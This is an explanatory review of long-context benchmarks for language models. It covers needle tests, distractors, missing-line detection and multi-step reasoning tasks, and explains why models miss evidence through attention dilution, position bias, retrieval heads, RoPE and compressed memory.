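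Accuracy fell faster with length when the needle was less similar to the question. On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the vaguest needles. The question and needle stayed the same as the text grew, so the later failures must come from the added text. This supports NoLiMa's result without relying on facts about Dresden. But each topic's comparison uses the four most similar needles and the four least similar, all written by hand, so one awkwardly worded needle could account for much of the difference.

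#### Distractors

For this experiment, Chroma chose a needle that closely resembled its question, so that models would find it easily when there were no distractors. It then wrote four distractors, which were similar to the needle but did not answer the question. One gave a professor's advice instead of a classmate's, another gave the classmate's *worst* advice, a third gave a high-school classmate's advice, and the fourth gave advice that the narrator no longer believed in.

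A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further, but some were more harmful than others. When the needle about writing was placed in the scientific papers, the distractors about the worst advice and the high-school advice appeared most often in wrong answers. A test with only one distractor may therefore measure how misleading that particular sentence is.

When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident but wrong answer.

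#### Similarity of needle and haystack

In Graham's essays, models had more trouble with the writing needles, which blended in, than with the search needles. In the scientific papers, the search needles blended in instead, but models found both kinds about equally often.

Chroma measured each needle's similarity to the five most similar passages in the haystack. In the essays, the writing needles averaged 0.529 and the search needles 0.368, a gap of 0.16. In the papers, the search needles averaged 0.654 and the writing needles 0.394, a gap of 0.26. The accuracy gap was smaller in the papers even though the similarity gap was larger, so blending in cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy. The writing needles may also have been harder.

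#### Shuffled and coherent text

On average, all 18 models did better when the planted sentence was in a shuffled essay than in a coherent one. One would expect the reverse, because the sentence interrupts the argument of a coherent essay and should stand out more.

Chroma has no explanation for this but suggests that research into how attention responds to structure might provide one. Haystacks made of scrambled sentences are easier than real documents, so tests that use them will overestimate how well a model handles contracts or reports.

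#### Two further experiments

Chroma's other two experiments had no planted needle. One used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved both scores but did not remove the gap.

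In the other, the models only had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". This required no search for meaning, yet accuracy fell steadily as the text grew. Because the reply grows with the input, we can't tell from this task whether the errors came from reading the text or writing the copy.

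### When there is nothing to match

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find what has been removed from a text, whereas a needle that shares no words with the question is still there. The model receives a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and must identify the missing lines. If the original sequence runs 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy runs 117, 125, 129, the answer is 121.

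The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes proposed on GitHub. They were short for a needle test, with the whole prompt averaging 5,000 tokens.

Recall alone would give full marks to a model that copied out the whole original, so Fu and colleagues used F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of the lines in the answer that really are missing:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When a tenth of the lines are removed, copying out the whole document gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, for an F1 of 18%. Mixtral-8x7B scored 4.9% on the poems, so it would have done better by copying out each poem in full. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average over the three kinds of document, at 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6% with reasoning and 66.9% without it. Code changes were the hardest, and no model scored above 40% on them.

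Fu and colleagues ran the reverse task on three models to check that the number of edits was not the problem. They inserted lines from the Harry Potter books at the same rate and asked the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in code, while a missing line was an ordinary part of its document. Inserting lines from other poems by the same poet would have been a closer match.

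Fu and colleagues think the attention mechanism explains why models miss deleted lines. A model searching for an inserted line can attend to its tokens, but a deleted line leaves none, and the lines on either side of the gap look normal. They tested this by putting the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something.

| Model | Poems | Poems with markers | Code | Code with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
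| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

The gains are large and fit the explanation, but they don't prove it, because a marker also turns the task back into an ordinary lookup, which would be easier for a person too. The model can take the line just before the marker, find the same line in the original by literal match, and copy what comes next.

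The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which was less expected. Fu and colleagues suggest that a high deletion rate often removes several lines in a row, which a model can copy out in one run, while scattered single lines force it to stop and start again.

Reasoning raised scores by about 8% on average for the two models tested with and without it, but it used about 8,000 extra tokens per question, more than the prompt itself contained. The models may have been rebuilding the document line by line to find where the copy differed. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. A short program that compares the two versions solves the task exactly, so a model that can run code doesn't need to rely on its attention.

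## Testing whether the model can use what it finds

A model can copy out a needle correctly and still give the wrong answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, show this with a puzzle in which x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 equals x2 + 46. When they asked for x3 straight away, the model answered 146. When they put 25,000 blank spaces between the puzzle and the question, the model restated every condition and worked out that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine x3.

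The basic needle test cannot detect when a model finds a fact but fails to use it, because the needle contains the answer word for word. Testers need questions that require a step beyond retrieval, and a separate check that the model found the facts.

### Three prompts per question

A tester can separate finding from using by sending three prompts for each question, each in a fresh conversation:

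1. The full input, with a request to copy out every passage needed for the answer.
2. The full input, with a request for the answer alone.
3. Only the correct passages, with the same request for the answer. This gives the oracle baseline.

| Evidence copied from full input | Answer from full input | Answer from evidence alone | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Using the evidence in a long input |
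| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Finding the evidence |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The question is too hard, or the scorer is at fault |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model guessed, or found the evidence but copied it badly |

The prompts have to be separate because asking for evidence can change the answer. Banerjee and colleagues asked models to cite the lines behind their answers to NoLiMa's two-hop questions. In texts of 200,000 characters, asking for citations lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 43.8% and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 43.8% to 68.8%. Each score is based on only 16 needle placements, but citing didn't help GPT-4o or hurt Sonnet 4 on these questions at any tested length.

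A correct copy in the first run shows that the model could find the passage, but it doesn't prove that the model found it in the second run, since only the first prompt tells it to search for evidence.

Published results often give only averages, but these still set a lower limit on how often a model can copy the evidence yet answers wrongly. If it answers 40% of the questions wrongly and fails to copy the evidence for 10%, that limit is 30% of the questions. The third run shows how many of those questions it would have failed anyway.

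### BABILong

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of short reasoning puzzles through books. The puzzles come from bAbI, an older set of 20 simple tasks in which characters move around and pick things up. One puzzle includes the sentences "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway". When asked where the milk is, a model has to combine the two to answer that it is in the hallway.

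A script places the puzzle sentences between the sentences of a book until the text reaches the chosen length, which can be millions of tokens. Old books often describe people walking into rooms, so the needles blend in better than a sentence recommending a sandwich would. Most puzzles also contain distractors, such as other characters' movements.

| Facts needed | Facts in the puzzle | Median score without the book |
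|---|---|---|
| One | 2 to 10 | 99% |
| Two | 2 to 68 | 64% |
| Three | 4 to 320 | 38% |

A typical 2024 model therefore failed most three-fact questions before the script added any filler, so a low score on them at 64,000 tokens is poor evidence that the model struggles with long contexts.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a score above 85% as satisfactory. On questions that needed one fact, most of the 34 models stayed above 85% only up to 4,000 tokens, while GPT-4 did so up to 16,000 and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. On questions that needed two facts, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 85% without the surrounding book text, and no model did with it.

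The paper is best known for concluding that popular models effectively use only 10–20% of their context. GPT-4 fits this, since 16,000 tokens is 12.5% of its 128,000-token window. But the percentage depends on the 85% threshold and comes mostly from the one-fact task, because few models passed the other tasks at any length.

Newer models can combine two facts in much longer inputs, at least when the filler is easy to distinguish from the facts. In one example from a test by Banerjee and colleagues, the facts, on separate lines, are that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand and that the company is based in Mumbai. The model must name the wearable launched by a Mumbai company. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of such questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, although the test used only ten pairs of facts.

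Kuratov and colleagues also tried search software that passes only the most relevant passages to the model. With it, the model answered about 60% of one-fact questions correctly but did worse than guessing on the others. A search for the milk finds the sentence in which Mary picks it up but can miss the sentence about the hallway, which doesn't mention milk.

Small models with special training did far better. One with 137 million parameters reads text in segments and carries a memory forward. It was trained on up to 16,000 tokens and still did well on one-fact questions at more than 10 million, so the puzzles can be solved even in very long texts. However, bAbI uses few names and objects, and Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can learn to spot the needles by their words, a shortcut that models without this training lack.

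Models' scores on MMLU, a set of short multiple-choice exam questions, had a correlation of 0.93 with their scores on RULER and 0.44 with their scores on BABILong, both tested at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. This suggests that BABILong adds more information than RULER about how models handle long inputs, though noisy scores would also lower the correlation.

### The Ancestral Trace Challenge

Li and colleagues argue that filler makes long-context tests too easy, because a model can succeed by concentrating on a few sentences. Some NeedleBench tasks still use filler, including one that hides two to five facts about family relationships in essays, but the Ancestral Trace Challenge has none, so every sentence matters.

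A small item in this style might read: "Ana is Ben's mother. Carl is Ana's father and also her lifelong mentor. Dora is Carl's mother. Who is Ben's eldest ancestor?" The answer is Dora, and a model needs all three links to find it. Other questions ask for someone's nth ancestor or descendant, or for the number of steps between two people. The names are random, and the number of needles doubles repeatedly from 2 to 512.

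Li and colleagues report the largest number of needles at which a model still gets at least half of the questions right, which they call ENL-50. A model that scores 80% with 32 needles, 55% with 64 and 30% with 128 has an ENL-50 of 64. They also report an average that weights each score by its number of needles:

weighted average = Σ(N × accuracy at N) / ΣN, for N = 2, 4, 8, …, 512

The weights add up to 1,022, so the 512-needle questions account for half of the total weight. A model that correctly answered every question with up to 64 needles and none with more would score 12.3%.

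This is the test that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did poorly on. Li and colleagues call one common failure "under-thinking", in which a model stops reasoning while the text still holds relevant facts. In the example above, it would name Carl and stop, although the next sentence says who his mother is.

*Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) objects that the challenge is just a chain of ordinary look-ups, much like RULER's variable tracking. Li and colleagues largely agree that each step is simple, but say it is difficult to make no mistakes over many steps. Errors accumulate as they do along a thread of needles, so answering half of the 512-link questions correctly would require about 99.86% accuracy per link.

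The challenge also adds steps and text at the same time, so when the score falls, it is unclear which of them caused the drop. A tester could find out by keeping the number of links at 64 and adding filler.

### Holding retrieval constant

Du and colleagues tried to rule out retrieval failure as an explanation. They put all the evidence in one block at the start of the input, where models usually find it most easily, then added filler and placed the question at the end. In a separate run, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

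With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy in solving them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Since only 3% of the recitations failed, those failures can explain at most 3 of the 24 points lost.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should distract a model very little. Next they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, leaving only the distance between evidence and question. In another version, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

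| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Spaces | Masked filler | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed variables | 96–97 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| School mathematics | 86–88 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU exam questions | 63 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Writing short programs | 57 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

Distraction accounts for some of the loss, since spaces did less harm than essays. But masking the filler worked no better than using spaces, so distance alone must also do harm. Moving the evidence next to the question recovered much of the loss on the variables and the programs but almost none on the exam questions. On those, the length of the input seems to matter regardless of where the evidence is.

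The title's "perfect retrieval" is too strong for some of the results. Mistral 7B's recitation of the exam questions fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens, more than its accuracy did. The study's biggest loss, on the variables task, may also be partly a retrieval failure, because the model has to pick three values out of fifty, while reciting the list only requires copying it in order. Llama's exam results are better evidence of a loss that retrieval failure doesn't explain, because the model needs the whole problem and could recite it.

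Larger commercial models generally lost much less when Du and colleagues tested them with spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and at most about 3 on any other task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. But a Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its replies were probably refusals or in the wrong format. Two of Claude's four rows of results are also identical, which suggests a copying error. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for these models because some occasionally refused to recite, so it is unclear how much of their losses came from failing to find the information and how much from failing to use it.

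#### The remedy

If length itself hurts performance, a shorter prompt should help. Du and colleagues had the model copy the relevant evidence out of the long input, then started a new conversation with only that copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler.

The method also raised the score without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so shortening the input probably explains most, but not all, of the gain. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER's question-answering tasks, where it had less lost accuracy to recover. The method requires a second call, and if the model leaves a necessary passage out of its copy, that passage will be missing from the second conversation.

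### Is retrieval or reading the bottleneck?

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, an October 2026 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, uses "retrieval" for a different step than Du and colleagues do, so its title only seems to contradict them. Banerjee and colleagues mean search software retrieving passages from a collection before the model sees anything, while Du and colleagues mean the model retrieving evidence from its own input, which Banerjee and colleagues would count as part of reading.

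Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from news articles. When the prompt held all the right articles and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly. When it held the ten top-ranked passages from a search of 609 articles, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. Over the full set of 2,255 questions, the top ten passages contained at least one needed fact 82% of the time but every needed fact only 19% of the time.

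This comparison favours the long prompt, which was certain to contain the right articles. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and also ran a fairer comparison, in which the software searched the same 11 scientific papers that the long prompt contained. All five models still did better with the full papers, by 5 to 13 points, which is only about two to five of the 38 answerable questions.

In the news test with the long prompt, GPT-5 gave the right answer and cited every necessary line for only 28% of the questions. A correct answer can therefore come with incomplete evidence, which matters to a lawyer or doctor who has to check it.

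#### When the needle contradicts what the model knows

Another experiment tested whether models use a needle that contradicts common knowledge. According to one needle, a character was lactose intolerant. According to a second needle in the ordinary version, a cappuccino contains milk. In the contradictory version, the second needle was changed to say that black coffee contains milk, so a model that follows the text has to conclude that the character cannot drink black coffee.

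On average across the models, correct answers fell from 76.2% with the true needle to 69.2% with the false one, and correct answers with full citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Models also cited both needles less often, so the averages do not show whether they overlooked the false claim or found it and rejected it. Asking a model to copy out everything the text says about black coffee would help distinguish the two.

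The gap between correct answers and correct answers with full citations narrows slightly in Banerjee and colleagues' averages, from 26.3 points to 25.2, although they describe it as widening. The two versions also name different foods and drinks, so some of the 7-point loss may come from the wording rather than the contradiction.

The two papers mostly measure different things, so both can be right. Their practical advice conflicts, though, since one favours short prompts and the other favours whole documents. Du and colleagues' remedy is one way to combine them, because the model sees the whole document first and then answers from its own extract. If a search is likely to miss something in a document, this is probably the safer way to shorten the prompt.

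### What makes a long input hard

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varies the task and keeps the input at about 128,000 tokens. The input is a list of random strings of letters, or "words", and the model has to find a group of consecutive words that meets a rule. For example, in the list "tor, bel, dun, fay, kip, sol, arc", the five words from "bel" to "sol" are in alphabetical order. The table shows the percentage of 100 lists that each model got right with a high reasoning setting.

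| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words that each meet a spelling rule | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Find all such groups | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| Find all such groups, with partial matches elsewhere | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five words in order within one of 20 lists | 1 | 2 | 10 |
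| Find five words in order, with eight near-sorted groups scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near-sorted groups close to the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |

(Opus's misses on the first task were all refusals, so its rise to 99 on the second is misleading.)

The spelling tasks show how much a single local clue helps. One rule might require the first word to begin with "qa", and another might require the second to contain "tr". In the easy version, no word outside the target meets any of the five rules, so one matching word is enough to locate the target. In the hard version, a quarter of all words meet one rule each, so the model has to check five words together, and its accuracy falls sharply.

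Finding words in alphabetical order is harder for most models because no single word is a clue, so the model has to compare neighbouring words. Finding the longest run is harder still. A model can stop searching once it has found five words in order, but to find the longest run it has to check the entire list and keep track of the longest one so far.

Models also struggle when a condition depends on another part of the input. In the version with 20 lists, a sorted group crosses each of the 19 boundaries between lists, and the prompt tells the model to reject these groups. The models were right about 5% of the time, which is what they would score by ignoring that instruction and picking one of the 20 sorted groups at random.

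The result for scattered near-sorted groups needs more caution. Just eight of these distractors, each with one pair of words out of order, seem to cut Opus's score from 97% to 1%. But of the 120 possible orders of five words, 4 are alphabetical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. A random list of 26,000 words therefore already contains roughly 870 near-sorted groups, and eight more should hardly matter. Chance also produces about 217 fully sorted groups, which the generating program is supposed to break up. If it left some in the scattered version, models could return a valid group and get no credit. In lists taken from real documents, the scattered distractors lowered Opus's score only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%.

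The scores also depend on how much a model can write before it answers. Jain and Velingker usually allowed about 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score for finding five words in order rose from 62% to 92%. A low score under a tight limit may mean that the model needed more tokens, so testers should report the limit and count the replies that hit it.

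With the larger allowance, Jain and Velingker also replaced the 26,000 words with 60,000 shorter ones, keeping the input at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 92% to 10%. Inputs with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in difficulty, so researchers who build a test from lists or records should report how many items the model has to search.

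## Why models miss the needle

Most language models find earlier text through attention. To predict the next token, the model compares its current position with every earlier token and gives each one a relevance score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the information stored at those tokens. If the needle gets most of the weight, its content dominates the average and the model can copy it. Many components called attention heads run this calculation in parallel, each scoring the text in its own way. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them.

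The softmax function turns the scores into weights. If token i has the score s_i, then

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Every token in the input adds something to the bottom of this fraction, even in a sentence about green grass.

### Attention dilution

Suppose the needle is a single token that scores 8 points higher than every filler token. Since e^8 is about 2,981, the needle counts as much as 2,981 filler tokens. With n filler tokens, its weight is 2,981 / (2,981 + n).

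| Filler tokens | Needle's weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The needle's score is the same in every row, but its weight shrinks because more tokens share the total. Researchers call this attention dilution. Keeping 74.9% of the weight on the needle among 100,000 filler tokens would require a lead of 12.6 points instead of 8, because each tenfold increase in filler adds 2.3 points to the required lead.

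*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the needle's attention score must exceed those of other tokens by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is hard for a model with fixed parameters. The paper also argues that writing out reasoning steps doesn't solve this, because a step can carry information from the needle only if the model attended to the needle while writing that step. This may be why reasoning in steps hardly helped Llama 3.3 70B on the hardest NoLiMa questions at 32,000 tokens.

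A common remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. In the example, the factor would rise from 1 at 1,000 tokens to 1.67 at 100,000. This would increase the needle's lead from 8 to 13.3 points and give the needle 86% of the weight. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a version of this for searching large document collections. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for the whole model is not enough, because different heads need different amounts of sharpening.

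Dilution doesn't always cause a wrong answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard what the irrelevant tokens contribute, so that even a small weight on the right token determines the output. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that a model could answer most questions with only a little attention left on the right passage. Dilution explains why longer inputs are harder, but the formula alone isn't enough to predict the length at which a model will fail.

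### Lost in the middle

In this simple form, dilution would affect a needle equally at every depth. But in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that position had a strong effect. They gave models real search queries with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer and kept everything else the same.

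Accuracy was usually highest when the relevant passage was at the very start or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle, so plotting accuracy against position gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points depending on the passage's position. Models with extended context windows did no better than the standard versions on inputs short enough for both.

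Liu and colleagues also put the question both before and after the material. A model normally processes each token using only the tokens before it, so a question that appears only at the end can't affect how the model processes the material. Repeating the question made key-value retrieval nearly perfect but barely changed the results on the real questions.

#### How much of the effect remains

On simple questions, the best models now show little or no position effect. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, spread 20 invented exchanges through transcripts of the television series *Friends* and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about them. The model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven context lengths, up to 92% of its million-token window. The test was easy, since it had no planted distractors or reworded questions. McKinnon works for Google, which makes the model.

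*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated Liu's design with 20 documents and newer models. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still had a slightly U-shaped curve, and DeepSeek's models had flatter curves when they reasoned first. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points.

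These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023 because the new test filled the input with randomly chosen documents, whereas Liu and colleagues used the most misleading ones a search could find. Some of the improvement may come from this easier filler. The gap between the best and worst positions also includes some chance variation, and 2.1 points is only about 10 questions in 500.

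Position still has large effects on harder tasks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a school mathematics problem among other solved problems, either in the middle or at the end of the input. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored lower with the problem in the middle, by 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points at 64,000 tokens, while three other new models stayed within 4 points. When the surrounding problems were shown without solutions, all four new models lost between 16 and 56 points. This result is weaker evidence that the models overlooked the right problem, because it may be unclear which of the many unsolved problems they should answer.

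Accuracy does not always follow a U-shaped curve as the needle moves through the input. *HELMET* found in 2024 that models generally did best with text near the end and that, in long inputs, they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. In tests by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled stated facts almost equally well at every depth. In the same tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a clear U-shaped curve on questions that required an inference, with accuracy near 50% in the middle.

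#### Where the U-shape comes from

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces the U-shape to the model's basic design. The first tokens feed into every later position, and their influence builds up from layer to layer. The last token has a direct path to the output, and tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Chowdhury found the same U-shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2. Untrained models can't answer questions, so the experiment measured how strongly each token influences the output, not how well a model retrieves it.

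Another explanation is that models learn the curve from their training data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, found that models trained on tasks requiring long-term recall did better with information at the start, while those trained on tasks requiring recent information did better with information at the end. Training on both kinds of task produced the U-shape.

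The two explanations are compatible, since training can strengthen or remove a tendency that the design creates. *LongCrafter* (2026) partly supports this. After training on the paper's own data, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B retrieved evidence almost perfectly at all positions. With other training sets, accuracy fell as the evidence appeared later in the context, to about 71% for Llama and 40% for Qwen in the worst cases.

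### Retrieval heads

Only a small share of a model's attention heads do most of the copying from distant text. Researchers call them retrieval heads and find them by testing the model on needle questions. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives the usual definition. A head retrieves a token if it puts its largest attention weight on that token in the needle just as the model writes the same token. A head that retrieves six of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.6 for that trial.

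*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the idea of retrieval heads and found that models derived from the same base model, including chat versions and versions with longer context windows, use the same ones. Extending a context window therefore seems to reuse the model's existing way of copying.

Researchers test whether these heads are necessary by setting their output to zero. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* did this on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. It scored heads more simply, by how often a head's largest attention weight fell on the needle as the answer began.

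| Model | Retrieval heads | Recall with all heads | Retrieval heads off | Same number of random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 | 100% | 58% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that OLMo needs these heads to retrieve the passphrase. Qwen's partial loss is harder to interpret, because Qwen may have other ways to retrieve it or the score may have missed some of its retrieval heads. A stricter score selected a set of heads in Qwen with only 22% overlap, so a list of retrieval heads depends on the method used to produce it.

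*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used just 16 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B to search texts of 128,000 tokens. The 2,048 tokens these heads selected contained the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for ordinary keyword search. Ma and colleagues found that the heads mainly match tokens, which helps explain why shared words make a needle easy to find. But the heads also beat keyword search by 24.2 percentage points at 8,000 tokens on NoLiMa, where questions and needles share few words, so they can match some related words.

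### Position encoding

Most current models mark each token's position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It pairs the numbers that an attention head compares and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and capture local word order, while others rotate slowly enough to distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart.

Fast pairs become less useful over long distances because they have turned many times, just as a clock's second hand doesn't show how many hours have passed. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* calculates that in a typical head with 64 pairs, about 53 give a consistent distance signal at 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000. The paper's method gives relevant sentences positions closer to the question without moving the text. On RULER's many-keys task, this raised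 the average score of IBM's Granite-3.3-8B from 66.0% to 85.1%. Its score on single-fact questions rose only from 78.6% to 78.8%, so distance seems to matter more when the model has to pick one key from many similar ones.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* provides evidence that the slow pairs matter. Setting the 32 slowest-turning of each head's 128 numbers to zero in 30 of OLMo's retrieval heads cut recall from 100% to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random numbers per head left it at 98%. Removing slow-turning numbers also reduced recall in the four other models tested, which came from three other model families.

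The study also examined the RoPE base, a setting that developers raise to slow the rotation and extend a context window. LLaMA-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47. This result doesn't support the worry that a high base might prevent retrieval heads from forming. The models differ in many other ways, however, so the comparison can't show that a higher base creates more heads.

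### Models with a fixed-size memory

Full attention keeps a separate record of every token, so memory use and the cost of each new token grow with the input. Recurrent and state-space models save both by compressing everything they have read into a block of numbers whose size never changes. As the text grows, the same block has to represent more of it, and details get lost. (Models that compress long time series face the same problem.)

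*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) compared several such designs in models with 3 billion parameters. In the paper's own method, the model keeps training on the input as it reads and stores what it learns in some of its weights. The compressing models also had a sliding window, which gave them normal attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of pass keys each model found on RULER's easiest task.

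| Design | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Full attention in one layer of six | 100 | 93 | 88 | 69 | 21 |
| Sliding window only | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Mamba 2 | 99 | 49 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Test-time training | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |

The window covers 50% of a 16,000-token input, 25% at 32,000, 12.5% at 64,000 and 6.25% at 128,000. The scores in the last four rows are close to these percentages, so these models apparently found the key only when it was still inside the window. Their compressed memory added almost nothing on this task. On the harder task with 32-digit identifiers, full attention found 64% at 128,000 tokens and the others found 3% to 6%.

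Yet the test-time training model predicted ordinary text better than the full-attention model at every position in the input. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression keeps what seems important and leaves out details that seem irrelevant. A needle is designed to be irrelevant to the surrounding text, and the model must select what to keep before it receives the question.

Compression can cause the same failure in an ordinary transformer. To save memory, some software shortens the model's record of the input before any question arrives. Ma and colleagues tested four such methods on 128,000-token inputs with several questions each. When the methods kept 2,048 entries of the record, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 6.9 and 10.3, compared with 69.4 when it had the full record. A tester who gets a surprisingly low score from a hosted model should find out whether the service compresses the record.

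A fixed-size memory can still hold a needle under easier conditions. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) found that two state-space models retrieved every needle from 2,000-token texts. Training can also teach a model which sentences to keep, as it probably did for the small memory model that Kuratov and colleagues tested on BABILong.

### Reading the pattern of failures

Different causes of missed needles tend to produce different patterns on a heat map, but a pattern only suggests a cause, and the tester still has to check that cause.

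| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A band of misses at one depth | Position bias, or a confusing passage in the filler | Reorder the filler and see whether the band stays at the same depth |
| Failure at every depth above one length | The input exceeds the trained length, or software has cut it | Count the tokens that reached the model, and put the needle right before the question |
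| Failure beyond a fixed distance from the end | A sliding window or a compressed memory | Plot the scores by distance in tokens |
| A gradual decline at all depths | Dilution or distractors | Keep the length and use filler that looks less like the needle |
| Scattered misses | Chance, odd needles or scoring errors | Repeat the failed cells with new needles and read the replies |

#### A band at one depth

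ChatGPT-5-mini's recall in Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's test dropped to about 80% at exactly 50% depth. This looks like position bias, but a passage at that point in the text might also have confused this one model. They made the haystacks of different lengths by condensing the same novels, so the 50% mark may fall at a similar point in the story each time. Reordering the text would separate the two explanations.

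The prompt's layout can also create or remove a band of low accuracy. In tests by Behera and colleagues, a transformer scored 7 points higher with the evidence at the start than in the middle. A different prompt template reduced the gap to 0.5 points. A tester should try at least two templates before attributing a band to the model.

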